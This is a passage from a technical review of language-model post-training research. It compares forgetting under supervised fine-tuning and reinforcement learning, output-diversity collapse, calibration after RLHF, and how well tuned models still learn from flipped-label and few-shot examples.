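| PathVQA (medical images) | 21.8 | 62.2 | 41.3 | 33.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 47.5 | 30.6 | 48.3 | 35.4 |

GRPO retained much more than SFT, but it also learned much less on PathVQA. ReMax, another reinforcement learning algorithm, lost 12 points on MMLU-Pro, so reinforcement learning doesn't always prevent forgetting. SFT on all seven tasks at once still lowered the MMLU-Pro score to 33.2, so training on the tasks in sequence was not the main cause of that loss.

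An earlier version of the paper attributed the reduced forgetting to how reinforcement learning calculates advantages, but Chen and colleagues' REINFORCE results are evidence against this. The 2026 version proposes that reinforcement learning forgets less because its updates are selective. GRPO does not update the model on prompts that it always or never gets right, whereas SFT pushes the model toward the reference answer every time.

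One of their own experiments fits this poorly. When they removed the prompts on which the model never succeeded in a few attempts, forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. It should have stayed the same if such prompts had no effect on training. Some of them may have become useful later, as the model improved. Selective updates may also be more a consequence of on-policy sampling than a separate cause, since even plain REINFORCE makes no change on average when all the model's responses to a prompt are correct.

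### Learning a teacher's style

The same correct answer can be worded in different ways, and SFT trains a model to copy the wording as well as the answer. In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ask whether copying the wording can cause forgetting by itself. They analyse a simple classifier with two possible answers and several ways to phrase each one. The teacher is always right but uses some phrasings more often than others, and the classifier outputs the phrasing it scores highest.

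Suppose the classifier gives the right answer a probability of 60%, with 10% on each of six phrasings, and the wrong answer 40%, nearly all of it on one phrasing that a later teacher favoured. The highest-scoring phrasing is then wrong, although the right answer is more probable overall. Liang and colleagues prove that SFT can create such errors on a task the classifier had mastered, while reinforcement learning with exact gradients creates none, because it rewards every correct phrasing equally.

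The proof assumes that the new task's prompts differ on average from a neutral centre and that the teacher's preference is stronger for one answer than for the other. The damage also disappears if SFT continues long enough with small steps, which resembles the dip and recovery that Ren and colleagues saw in language models. In simulations with a teacher who had no preferred phrasing, the gap vanished when each update averaged over 10,000 prompts, but SFT still made more errors when it learned from one prompt at a time.

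This account may explain part of the KL result. The classifier starts with no preference among phrasings, so a teacher with no preference is also the closest to the starting model. The match between teacher and student also matters in larger models. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on solutions from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B than in Qwen3-14B, which is from the teacher's family.

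### Would better-tuned SFT close the gap?

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that SFT forgets far less than researchers have assumed. Several earlier studies used one fixed recipe, or chose the learning rate that scored best on the new task, which can favour large, destructive updates. Lai and colleagues, for example, used a learning rate ten times higher for SFT than for reinforcement learning.

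The objection applies less to Shenfeld and colleagues, who compared the best trade-offs over many settings. Still, they tried no SFT learning rate below 0.00001 on the language models, and a lower one might have done better. Chen and colleagues tested a lower rate for SFT on the model's own samples. It reduced forgetting, but the model never reached the same score on the new task, even after ten epochs. Whether SFT can match reinforcement learning may therefore depend on the task and on how much the model has to learn.

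### Separating the explanations

A model's own responses are usually close to its starting distribution, familiar in style and within its ability, so most experiments change all of these at once. Three comparisons could separate them, provided that the models reach equal accuracy on the new task and the researchers tune the learning rate for each method:

- Give GRPO an extra reward for correct but unusual answers, until its KL from the base model equals that of an SFT run. If KL determines forgetting, both models should forget equally. If on-policy training helps in some other way, GRPO should still forget less.
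- Prepare two SFT datasets at the same KL from the base model, one with unfamiliar phrasing and the other with unfamiliar methods of solution. More forgetting from the first would suggest that style does particular damage.
- Run SFT only on prompts that the model gets right some of the time. If selective updates explain the advantage of reinforcement learning, this should remove most of SFT's forgetting, even with a teacher's responses.

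## What happens to the variety and calibration of answers?

Post-training can change how a model spreads probability over its answers even when it leaves the model's abilities intact. Tuned models usually give less varied answers than their base models when given the same prompt repeatedly. They are also often more confident than their accuracy justifies.

### Measuring variety and calibration

A model's answers can vary within a prompt, when it responds to the same prompt several times, or across different prompts. A model with one fixed joke about cats and another about dogs has some variety across prompts but none within them. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment with summaries, RLHF reduced variety mainly within prompts.

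Researchers measure variety of wording by counting distinct phrases. They measure variety of meaning by using an embedding model to compute the average distance between pairs of answers. The Vendi score turns the pairwise distances into an effective number of different answers. For 16 answers, the score is 16 if all are completely unrelated, 1 if all are identical, and about 1.3 if 15 are identical and one is unrelated.

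Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model answers ten questions, each with 80% confidence. It is well calibrated if about eight answers are right and overconfident if only five are. A common measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose the model is instead 90% confident on five questions and 60% confident on the other five, and gets three right in each group. The gaps are 30 points and zero, so the error is 15 points. "Confidence" can mean either the probability that the model gives an answer or the confidence it states in words, and the two can differ.

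Variety and calibration both matter for few-shot use. A few examples can override a model's mild preference for one answer, but they have little effect when the model already puts nearly all its probability on that answer. Overconfidence also makes it hard to tell whether the examples have settled the question, since the model is nearly certain either way.

### Small reward gaps, large probability gaps

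Some of the narrowing follows from the RLHF objective itself. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the familiar KL-regularised optimum, written as a ratio between two responses:

ln( π*(A)/π*(B) ) = ln( π₀(A)/π₀(B) ) + (r_A − r_B)/β

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if A's reward is 0.1 higher than B's, labellers prefer A only 52.5% of the time. But if the starting policy gives A and B the same probability, that gap makes A 148 times as likely as B at β = 0.02, a value that worked well for InstructGPT, and about 2.7 × 10⁴³ times as likely at β = 0.001.

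On this account, a model that always gives nearly the same answer may be the correct solution to the objective its developers set, and better optimisation wouldn't restore the variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces the pressure towards uniform answers to the expected reward, and the KL penalty only opposes that pressure. A training run that stops short of the optimum will narrow the range of answers less than these ratios suggest.

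The argument is weaker when all good answers earn the same reward, as they do with automatic checks. Correct answers then keep their original proportions to one another, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure too, because a correct answer that was rare at the start stays rare relative to the others. But the objective doesn't reduce the variety of correct answers, so any reduction must come from the training process.

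Researchers disagree about whether a different penalty would help. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) found that penalising KL(tuned‖base) produced a single style of solution, while penalising KL(base‖tuned) produced several. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum can be narrow under either penalty, and their method, MARA, changes the rewards instead. It takes one common answer above a chosen quality threshold as an anchor. Every other answer y above the threshold gets the anchor's reward plus β ln(π₀(anchor)/π₀(y)), so answers that were rarer under the starting model π₀ get a larger bonus. The starting probabilities then cancel, and all answers above the threshold are equally likely at the optimum. In their experiments, MARA improved both quality and variety in language models and in models that design molecules.

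Raters may add to the narrowing if they favour familiar text. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one is worded more commonly and is four times as likely under the starting model. If labellers choose the common one 53% of the time, the reward gap is about 0.12. At β = 0.02, the optimum favours the common answer by about 1,600 to 1, up from 4 to 1. More generally, if familiarity adds α ln π₀(y) to the reward, the optimum raises the starting odds between equally good answers to the power 1 + α/β. Even a slight preference for familiar text would therefore be enough to narrow the answers, though the calculation doesn't establish that raters have one. The effect would matter most for stories, names and jokes, where many answers are equally good.

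### Preference collapse

The starting model's own leanings can also outweigh the labellers' preferences. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider two responses to one prompt. Let s be the first response's share of the probability under the starting model, and h the share of labellers who prefer it. At β = 1, its share at the RLHF optimum is

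sh / ( sh + (1 − s)(1 − h) )

One of Xiao and colleagues' sample prompts asks for a drink suggestion, with tea and coffee as the possible responses. If 60% of labellers prefer tea but the starting model suggests it only 10% of the time, the optimal policy under the KL penalty suggests tea 14% of the time. It matches the labellers' preferences only if the starting model suggests both drinks equally often. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which the model virtually disregards a minority's preferences, preference collapse. Removing the KL penalty doesn't help, because the optimal policy then always gives the majority's preferred answer, even if only 51% of labellers prefer it.

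To test this in practice, Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The starting model's share was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. This is weaker evidence of lost opinions than it appears. As they note, a longer response tends to have a far lower probability because more token probabilities are multiplied together. A model can also express one opinion in many ways, so a particular sentence recommending tea can be very improbable even if the model often recommends tea.

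Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus of −ln π(y|x), which makes each response's probability proportional to e^r at the optimum. On OPT-1.3B, this raised the perplexity of the model's text to 2,344, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF, so they restricted the bonus to text to which the starting model assigns a reasonably high probability. With this restriction, the KL divergence between the tuned model's preferences and the reward model's was 1.57 on Llama-2-7B, compared with 2.23 under ordinary RLHF, and 0.68 on OPT-1.3B, compared with 1.16. Matching labellers' preferences this way suits matters of taste, but if 30% of labellers prefer the wrong answer to a factual question, it would train the model to give that answer some of the time.

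### Which training stage reduces variety?

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety after each stage of training for Olmo 3 7B. They tested 13 checkpoints on 15 tasks, drew 16 answers to each prompt, and removed any written reasoning before comparing the answers. The Think and Instruct versions go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, while the RL-Zero versions skip the first two stages. The table gives the change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety:

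| Version | SFT | DPO | RL | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero (average) | – | – | −7 | 93 |

SFT reduced variety the most, even though its loss function tends to preserve the variety in the demonstrations. The Think demonstrations probably had little variety, because only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the reasoning and answers. SFT for the Instruct version started from the Think SFT checkpoint, used answers from a wider range of sources, and recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety. This left more variety for DPO to remove. The number of teacher models is a plausible cause, but the two datasets also differ in other ways, and the study did not test this factor separately.

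The RL-Zero models may have kept their variety partly because training changed them so little. They solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems, close to the base model's 56% and far below Think's 93%. Their result therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless to variety. The type of reward also mattered, as models kept 99% of the base model's variety when rewarded for following precise instructions and 88% when rewarded for working code.

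Variety of wording and variety of meaning can move in opposite directions. On story writing, the Think model scored higher than the base model for variety of wording (0.80 versus 0.23) but lower for variety of meaning (0.20 versus 0.54). *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) made a related distinction between the spread of next-token probabilities and the variety of whole outputs, and found that SFT and reward-based training affect them differently. The choice of measure can therefore change which training stage appears to reduce variety.

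### The effect of the chat format

Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning. Accuracy fell on every checkable task, but variety did not recover, so they conclude that the narrowing is in the weights.

Tuned models tend to give more varied answers without the chat template, the set of markers that divides a conversation into the user's and the assistant's turns. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, gave five tuned models the same instructions with and without the template on nine tasks. Answers were more varied without it in 41 of the 45 comparisons. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, the average distance between completions of the same short story was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. In another test, 1,024 requests for a random news item produced overwhelmingly science stories with the template, but a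 mixture that included sport, health and politics without it. Plain-text labels for the two speakers restored only part of the variety.

The template probably cues the style the model learned in fine-tuning. If so, the weights retain some of the base model's variety, but it rarely appears in ordinary chat. But some of the gain in variety from plain prompts may come from poor answers, since rambling or off-topic text also increases the distance between embeddings. Yun and colleagues also found that scores on mathematics and following precise instructions fall when the prompt format differs from the one used in fine-tuning.

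### Counting only good answers

Random text is extremely varied but useless, so Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, counted only answers that were both valid and different from one another. They gave Llama models and their tuned versions 108 open-ended programming tasks and sampled 32 programs for each task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned an output on every test input. Two programs counted as different if their outputs differed on any test input.

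By this measure, tuned models produced more variety than base models, and models trained with reinforcement learning produced more than SFT models. But among valid programs alone, preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than SFT models did. Both results can be true. If one model writes 6 valid programs in 32 attempts, all different, and another writes 24, of which 12 are different, the second repeats itself more but still produces twice as many different valid programs. This advantage might shrink over thousands of attempts, as the second model produces fewer new programs. Running without errors is also a low standard for a good program. Results on 100 creative-writing prompts were similar, but a language model judged both quality and similarity in that test.

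Karouzos and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers to separate the variety lost by eliminating errors from the variety lost because correct answers became more alike. When they counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss in variety remained on the HumanEval programming problems, compared with about 60% in mathematics and 83% on IFEval. Most of the loss on HumanEval therefore came from eliminating errors, while most of the loss on IFEval came from correct answers becoming more alike.

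The variety of answers matters when a developer samples many answers and takes the most common one. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without reasoning were both about 49% accurate, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points and the Think model's by 7.

Narrowing is also more harmful on some tasks than others. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) gives coding as a case where it helps, because models produce efficient code more often. But models wrote only positive reviews of books that had a mixed reception.

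### Narrowing as overtraining

Training for too long may also reduce variety. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where automatic checks determine the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems for 20 epochs, with eight attempts per problem, and tracked Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Between epochs 5 and 20, average Pass@1 on two hard benchmarks barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping at epoch 5 would have preserved more variety with little loss of accuracy.

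Their explanation is that training most often reinforces the correct solution the model already samples most often, which makes rarer correct solutions less likely. This could account for narrowing among equally rewarded answers, which the formula for the optimum doesn't predict.

Many updates also go to problems that the model can already solve. If its success rate on a problem is one in eight, it is practically certain to succeed at least once in 256 attempts, so further training can't raise Pass@256. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. But one success in eight attempts is a noisy estimate of the true success rate. A problem with a true rate of 0.5% produces at least one success in eight attempts about 4% of the time, and its Pass@256 is only 72%, so some of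 the updates they consider wasted could still help. Their account is also based on mathematics problems with checkable answers. A preference reward that ranks one good answer above another would add further pressure to narrow the range of answers.

### Calibration before and after tuning

Sharpening a model's probabilities can raise its accuracy while damaging its calibration. Suppose a model answers two-option questions, giving its first choice a probability of 70% each time, and the first choice is right on 70% of the questions. The model is perfectly calibrated, and if it samples its answers, it is right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A policy that maximises the reward for correct answers would always give the first choice, which raises accuracy to 70% but confidence to 100%.

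OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 was prominent early evidence that post-training can harm calibration. The base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were close to its actual accuracy, but they matched it less closely after post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the report in describing a general pattern in which instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves.

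Early studies reached different conclusions about which training stage harms calibration. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's probabilities. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning significantly harmed calibration and that RLHF did little further harm. Both could be right, because RLHF usually follows instruction tuning, so comparing a base model with a finished chat model measures their combined effect.

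A user can also ask the model to state its confidence. *Just Ask for Calibration* found that, for models trained with RLHF, stated confidence was better calibrated than the models' probabilities, and that it improved further when the model first listed several possible answers. But RLHF can distort stated confidence too. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models give higher scores to responses that state high confidence, regardless of their quality. Including confidence scores in the reward model's training reduced calibration error, with performance comparable to that of ordinary PPO.

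Recent work still finds instruction-tuned models overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) attributes part of this overconfidence to the conversational format. The models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it.

Scoring rules also encourage overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points out that most benchmarks give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". If a model assigns an answer a 20% probability of being correct, guessing has an expected score of 0.2 points, while "I don't know" scores zero. If benchmarks deducted one point for a wrong answer, guessing would have a positive expected score only when that probability was above 50%.

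## Do aligned models still learn from examples in the prompt?

Tuned models still learn from examples, but less reliably when the examples conflict with the model's default answers. On tasks with one right answer, they use examples about as well as base models or better. In several experiments, they were worse than base models at following labels that contradict their usual meaning and at predicting a particular person's answers.

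### Flipped labels

A flipped-label prompt creates this conflict deliberately by reversing every label, as in the example of the contrarian viewer:

```
Classify the sentiment of each review as POS or NEG.

Review: A warm and very funny film.       Label: NEG
Review: I wanted my money back.           Label: POS
Review: Superb from the opening shot.     Label: NEG
Review: A dull, clumsy sequel.            Label:
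```

The answer consistent with the examples is POS. To give it, a model has to classify the last review as negative, detect that every label so far is reversed, treat the reversal as a rule rather than a series of mistakes, and output the opposite label to its own classification. The instruction at the top makes this harder because it calls for the labels' ordinary meaning. Ignoring a reversed label can also be sensible. If only one label in twenty were reversed, it would most likely be the prompt writer's mistake.

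Researchers also use prompts that replace the labels with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar". The model still has to learn from the examples which word goes with which kind of review, but it has no familiar meaning to override. A model that succeeds with these labels but fails with flipped ones can learn a mapping from the examples, as long as it doesn't conflict with what the labels normally mean.

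### PaLM and Flan-PaLM

*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues, 2023) reports both tests on PaLM, a family of Google base models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. It compares these with Flan-PaLM, the same models after instruction tuning.

Instruction tuning improved performance when the examples in the prompt used foo and bar as labels. The smallest Flan-PaLM beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6% and nearly matched the 62-billion-parameter PaLM.

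Instruction tuning made models worse at following examples with flipped labels. Jerry Wei and colleagues scored answers against the ordinary labels, so when every example was flipped, a model that followed the examples perfectly would score 0% and one that guessed would score 50%. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while no Flan-PaLM model fell below 50%, even with 16 flipped examples of each label. The researchers concluded that instruction tuning improves the ability to learn new mappings but strengthens the reliance on familiar meanings even more.

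Model size also mattered. Small base models largely ignored the flipped labels, and even the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy fell only to the level of guessing. But text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the InstructGPT family, fell from 90.3% with correct examples to 22.5% with flipped ones, so a tuned model can still override familiar meanings. The researchers didn't compare it with GPT-3 because they couldn't tell whether the two differed only in instruction tuning.

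Flan-PaLM's training data probably contributed to its result. The tasks used ordinary words as labels, and some prompts included worked examples, so the model was trained on examples that agreed with the labels' meanings. These models are also several generations old, and their tuning was much narrower than the post-training of a current assistant.

### Inverted labels on newer models

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the test on eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, with up to eight examples, and concluded that models of this size can't flip their labels. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero on every task. However, this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the inverted one. Those two labels always differ, so the rate would be zero even for a model that followed the examples perfectly.

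The accuracy figures are more useful. Llama 3.1 8B is the only model that appears in both a base and a tuned version. These are its scores against the ordinary labels, with eight examples, on the five tasks that have two labels:

| Task | Base, correct examples | Base, flipped examples | Tuned, correct examples | Tuned, flipped examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 91.9 | 37.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 |
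| IMDB (film reviews) | 92.2 | 41.1 | 93.7 | 48.4 |
| ETHOS (hate speech) | 75.2 | 34.6 | 66.8 | 53.7 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 77.3 | 60.1 | 78.4 | 71.6 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 71.1 | 54.4 | 64.6 | 44.7 |

Both the base model and the tuned model followed the examples to some extent, and the base model usually followed them more. Flipping the labels in the examples lowered the base model's accuracy by 36 points on average and the tuned model's by 26. On SST-2, the base model gave the flipped label 63% of the time and the tuned model 53%.

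Accuracy was still falling when the experiment stopped at eight examples. On SST-2, the base model scored 83.4% with two flipped examples, 66.4% with four and 37.4% with eight. These results don't rule out that the model could learn the rule from more examples.

The three remaining tasks have more than two labels, so a fall in accuracy may reflect confusion rather than learning from the examples. For news topics, the inverted examples replaced each of the four labels with the next one. The tuned Llama gave the true label 43.9% of the time and the shifted label 20.8%, so about 35% of its answers matched neither.

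Krishna Kumar's prompts also began with an instruction to classify the text in the ordinary way. A tuned model is trained to follow instructions, so it may have given more weight to the instruction and less to the examples, which is different from being unable to learn from examples. This explanation is less likely for Flan-PaLM, because Jerry Wei and colleagues used a bare input-and-output format.

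Other experiments suggest that small models and tuned models can learn contrary labels under some conditions. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave the tuned Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of financial news with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" swapped. The model learned the new mapping, but it needed many more examples than it did to adopt a persona. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with just over a billion parameters learned flipped labels on some tasks.

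How well examples in the prompt work also depends on the task. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) describes a puzzle about whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with the answers "yes" and "no" reversed. Examples in the prompt worked badly on this puzzle, and fine-tuning on the reversed answers worked much better.

### Predicting one person's answers

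Sorensen and colleagues tested steerability on tasks more realistic than reversing labels. Many of these tasks require a model to predict how a particular person will respond. In one, the prompt gives some of a person's answers to the World Values Survey, and the model has to predict the next. In another, it has to predict which chatbot response a particular user preferred.

The researchers compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt described the task and gave a series of examples, in at most 1,024 tokens, and the researchers averaged the scores over different numbers of examples. They tried three prompt formats on each tuned model and kept the best, so a badly chosen format is unlikely to explain the tuned models' results.

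They ran the same test on eight general benchmarks, including MMLU and ordinary sentiment classification. These are the numbers of comparisons in which tuning changed accuracy by a statistically significant amount:

| Effect of tuning on accuracy | Steerability tasks | General ability tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 7 | 8 |
| No significant change | 33 | 13 |
| Lower | 35 | 2 |
| Total reported | 76 | 24 |

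One comparison in each column is missing from the published counts, but this doesn't change the pattern. Two of the seven gains on steerability tasks came from predicting people's chatbot preferences, and developers train assistants to satisfy similar preferences.

A significant drop can still be small. Sorensen and colleagues give exact scores for five multiple-choice steerability tasks, which makes 15 comparisons across the three models. Tuning lowered accuracy in nine and raised it in six, and the average change was almost exactly zero. On the World Values Survey, the three models lost between 0.5 and 2.2 points. Any large losses must therefore be on the other tasks, and the count of 35 is better evidence that the effect is common than that it is large.

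Examples also did less to widen the tuned models' range of answers. In a separate test, the researchers made 22 requests with many right answers, such as a prime number or a car brand, and counted the distinct valid answers in 100 attempts. The table gives averages over the three models:

| Prompt | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5.8 | 11.7 |
| Three examples only | 37.2 | 21.5 |
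| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 |

Without examples, the base models rarely produced a valid answer, but three examples mostly fixed this. The tuned models gave mostly valid answers from a description alone but often repeated them, and adding examples only partly reduced the repetition.

### Why loss rose more than accuracy fell

Tuning looks much more harmful when the measure is loss. On multiple-choice steerability tasks, tuning raised the loss of Gemma and Qwen models in all 50 comparisons with their base versions. For Llama, tuning raised the loss in 11 comparisons, left it about the same in 11 and lowered it in three. On tasks with free-text answers, tuning raised the loss in 117 of 144 comparisons and lowered it in two.

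Accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks first. The loss also depends on the model's confidence, because it is calculated from the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer. Suppose each question has two options. A cautious model gives its first choice a probability of 60% and is right 60% of the time, for an average loss of 0.67. A second model is right 65% of the time but always gives its first choice a probability of 99.9%. Its average loss is 2.42, because the loss on each mistake is ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9.

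Two of the multiple-choice tasks show how this works out in real models:

| Model and task | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Loss, base | Loss, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, chatbot preferences | 38.0 | 44.6 | 1.62 | 4.94 |
| Gemma, World Values Survey | 42.1 | 40.4 | 1.50 | 4.10 |
| Qwen, chatbot preferences | 52.0 | 46.3 | 1.47 | 4.39 |
| Qwen, World Values Survey | 41.1 | 40.6 | 1.74 | 4.35 |
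| Llama, chatbot preferences | 36.0 | 39.5 | 1.76 | 1.77 |
| Llama, World Values Survey | 41.6 | 39.4 | 1.57 | 1.76 |

In the first row, the tuned Gemma picked the user's preferred response more often than the base model did, but its loss tripled from 1.62 to 4.94. The typical probability given to the right answer (a geometric mean) therefore fell from 20% to 0.7%. When the tuned model was wrong, it gave the right answer a probability close to zero.

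Much of the increase in loss therefore comes from overconfidence, which is easier to fix than a failure to learn from examples. If the second model in the two-option case lowered its confidence to 65% on every question, it would give the same answers and its loss would drop to 0.65, below the cautious model's. Accuracy better measures whether a model has picked up a person's tastes, and the damage to accuracy is smaller.

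Llama is also an exception. Tuning barely changed its loss on these two tasks, and its confidence matched its accuracy better after tuning on four of the five multiple-choice tasks. The prompt format may partly explain this. Llama did best with plain text, while Gemma and Qwen did best with a chat format, which tends to narrow a tuned model's answers.

### The strong-prior hypothesis

Sorensen and colleagues suggest three reasons for the loss of steerability but test none of them. Tuning may give a model very strong priors that examples can't easily override, over-optimise it for tasks with a single right answer, or overfit it to particular benchmarks.

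Bayes' rule makes the first idea precise. In the calculation about the contrarian viewer, each reversed label multiplied the odds in favour of the reversed rule by 19. If a reader expects a quarter of all labels to be mistakes under either rule, each reversed label multiplies the odds by only 3, and eight of them multiply the odds by 3⁸ = 6,561. That raises a prior probability of 0.1 for the reversed rule to above 0.99, but a prior of one in a million to only about 0.007.

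The numbers in this illustration weren't measured from any model, and they make strong priors look easier to overcome than they were in the experiments. If each example favours the flipped rule by 3 to 1, 13 examples are enough to make that rule more likely than not, even from a prior of one in a million. Flan-PaLM was given 32 flipped examples on a task with two labels and still didn't switch. An ideal reader would need a prior of less than one in 10¹⁵ to resist that many.

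One way to close this gap is to suppose that each additional example counts for less. Bigelow and colleagues describe learning from N examples with the formula

log odds = b + γ N^(1−α)

where b is the log of the prior odds, γ is the weight of the evidence, and α sets how quickly additional examples lose force. With α = 0, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. The next table uses α = 0.5, chosen only for illustration, and keeps the ratio of 3 to 1 for a single example:

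| Prior for the flipped rule | Examples needed to reach 50%, α = 0 | Examples needed to reach 50%, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 4 |
| One in a million | 13 | 159 |

When evidence accumulates this slowly, the strength of the prior determines whether a prompt needs a few lines or several pages. Bigelow and colleagues added a term to the formula for an intervention on the model's internal activations, fitted it to part of their data and tested it on the rest. For the swapped financial labels, its predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the model's behaviour. The formula also implies that as examples are added, behaviour changes slowly at first, then abruptly, then levels off, so a test with eight examples can end just before the abrupt change.

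The researchers could make the model need more or fewer examples by adding a fixed vector to its activations, which is the effect that changing its prior should have. This supports the view that examples have to outweigh a prior. It doesn't show that tuning strengthens the prior, because every model in the experiment was already tuned.

In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) fitted a Bayesian formula to the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. For behaviour that safety training discourages, the fit gave the tuned model a lower prior, but enough examples could still outweigh it. This suggests that tuning changes how readily a model turns to a task more than what it knows about the task.

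There are two reasons for caution. Arora and colleagues point out that curves with no Bayesian basis fitted the data about equally well, so the fitted "prior" may not correspond to anything inside the model. The comparison also concerns behaviour that developers had deliberately suppressed, and tuning may differently affect an unusual set of survey answers, which nobody suppresses on purpose.

The tuned models did better than the base models when the labels were "foo" and "bar". This fits the hypothesis well, because a strong prior about the meaning of words cannot affect how a model treats meaningless labels.

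Overconfidence fits it less well. An ideal reader who gave every ordinary label a probability of 99.9% would give a flipped one at most 0.1%. If the flipped rule gave that label 99.9%, each example would multiply the odds in favour of the flipped rule by at least 999, and three examples would be enough to convince the reader even from a prior of one in a million. A model that is nearly certain of its answers but reacts slowly to contrary examples either treats them as mistakes or doesn't weigh them in a Bayesian way.

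### What comparisons with a finished model can't settle

Most of this evidence comes from small models. Sorensen and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion parameters, and Krishna Kumar's study included models with up to 12 billion. Size strongly affected how PaLM models responded to flipped labels, and Bigelow and colleagues found that the tuned Llama 3.1 70B adopted a persona after a few examples, while smaller models often needed more. The best current assistants may therefore be much easier to steer than these results suggest.

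The comparisons also can't show which kind of training is responsible. Released tuned models combine supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, so comparing the base model with the finished one measures their combined effect. Sorensen and colleagues suspect two causes: reinforcement learning pushes a model to settle on the highest-reward answer, and training emphasizes tasks with one right answer. They propose measuring steerability during and after each stage, but their own experiments instead test a remedy, Spectrum Tuning. Flan-PaLM is easier to interpret because its tuning consisted of supervised training on instructions. That training alone was enough to make the model less likely to follow flipped labels.

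## Do the training methods differ in their effect on few-shot behaviour?

Existing experiments don't rank supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning by their effect on few-shot behaviour. In controlled tests, all three made models harder to steer when the training pushed consistently in one direction. Where one method looked better than another, the training data usually differed too.

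### Training a model toward one side

Dierking and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, a choice that reflects comfort with uncertainty. Others set individual goals against group loyalty, or deference to leaders against equal standing. For each of six such dimensions, they trained one copy of a model to prefer one side and a second copy to prefer the other. They set aside just over half the questions for testing, including all those about work or family.

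To measure a model's default, they asked the question on its own. To measure steerability, they described one side as a principle and told the model to follow it regardless of what the model would otherwise recommend. They counted a question as steerable only if the model chose the matching answer for both sides. A model that always chose the same side would score 0%, and one that guessed would score about 25%.

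They ran SFT on Llama-3.1, Gemma-4 and GPT-4.1 mini, RLHF on Llama-3.1, and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini. All the training used multiple-choice questions, but they also tested free-text answers, which a language model rated from 1 to 7. These are the averages for SFT on Llama-3.1:

| Measure | Start | 48 updates | 1,314 updates | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default in free text (4 = balanced, 7 = trained side) | 4.00 | 5.54 | 6.11 | 6.09 |
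| Told to take the opposite side, free text (7 = fully does) | 6.28 | 5.94 | 4.89 | 5.12 |
| Steerable questions, multiple choice | 88% | 27% | 0.7% | 0.9% |

By the end of training, the model chose the trained side on every multiple-choice question by default. The results were almost the same for questions about work and family, so the model had learned a general leaning rather than just answers on particular topics. Steerability fell much less in free text than in multiple choice.

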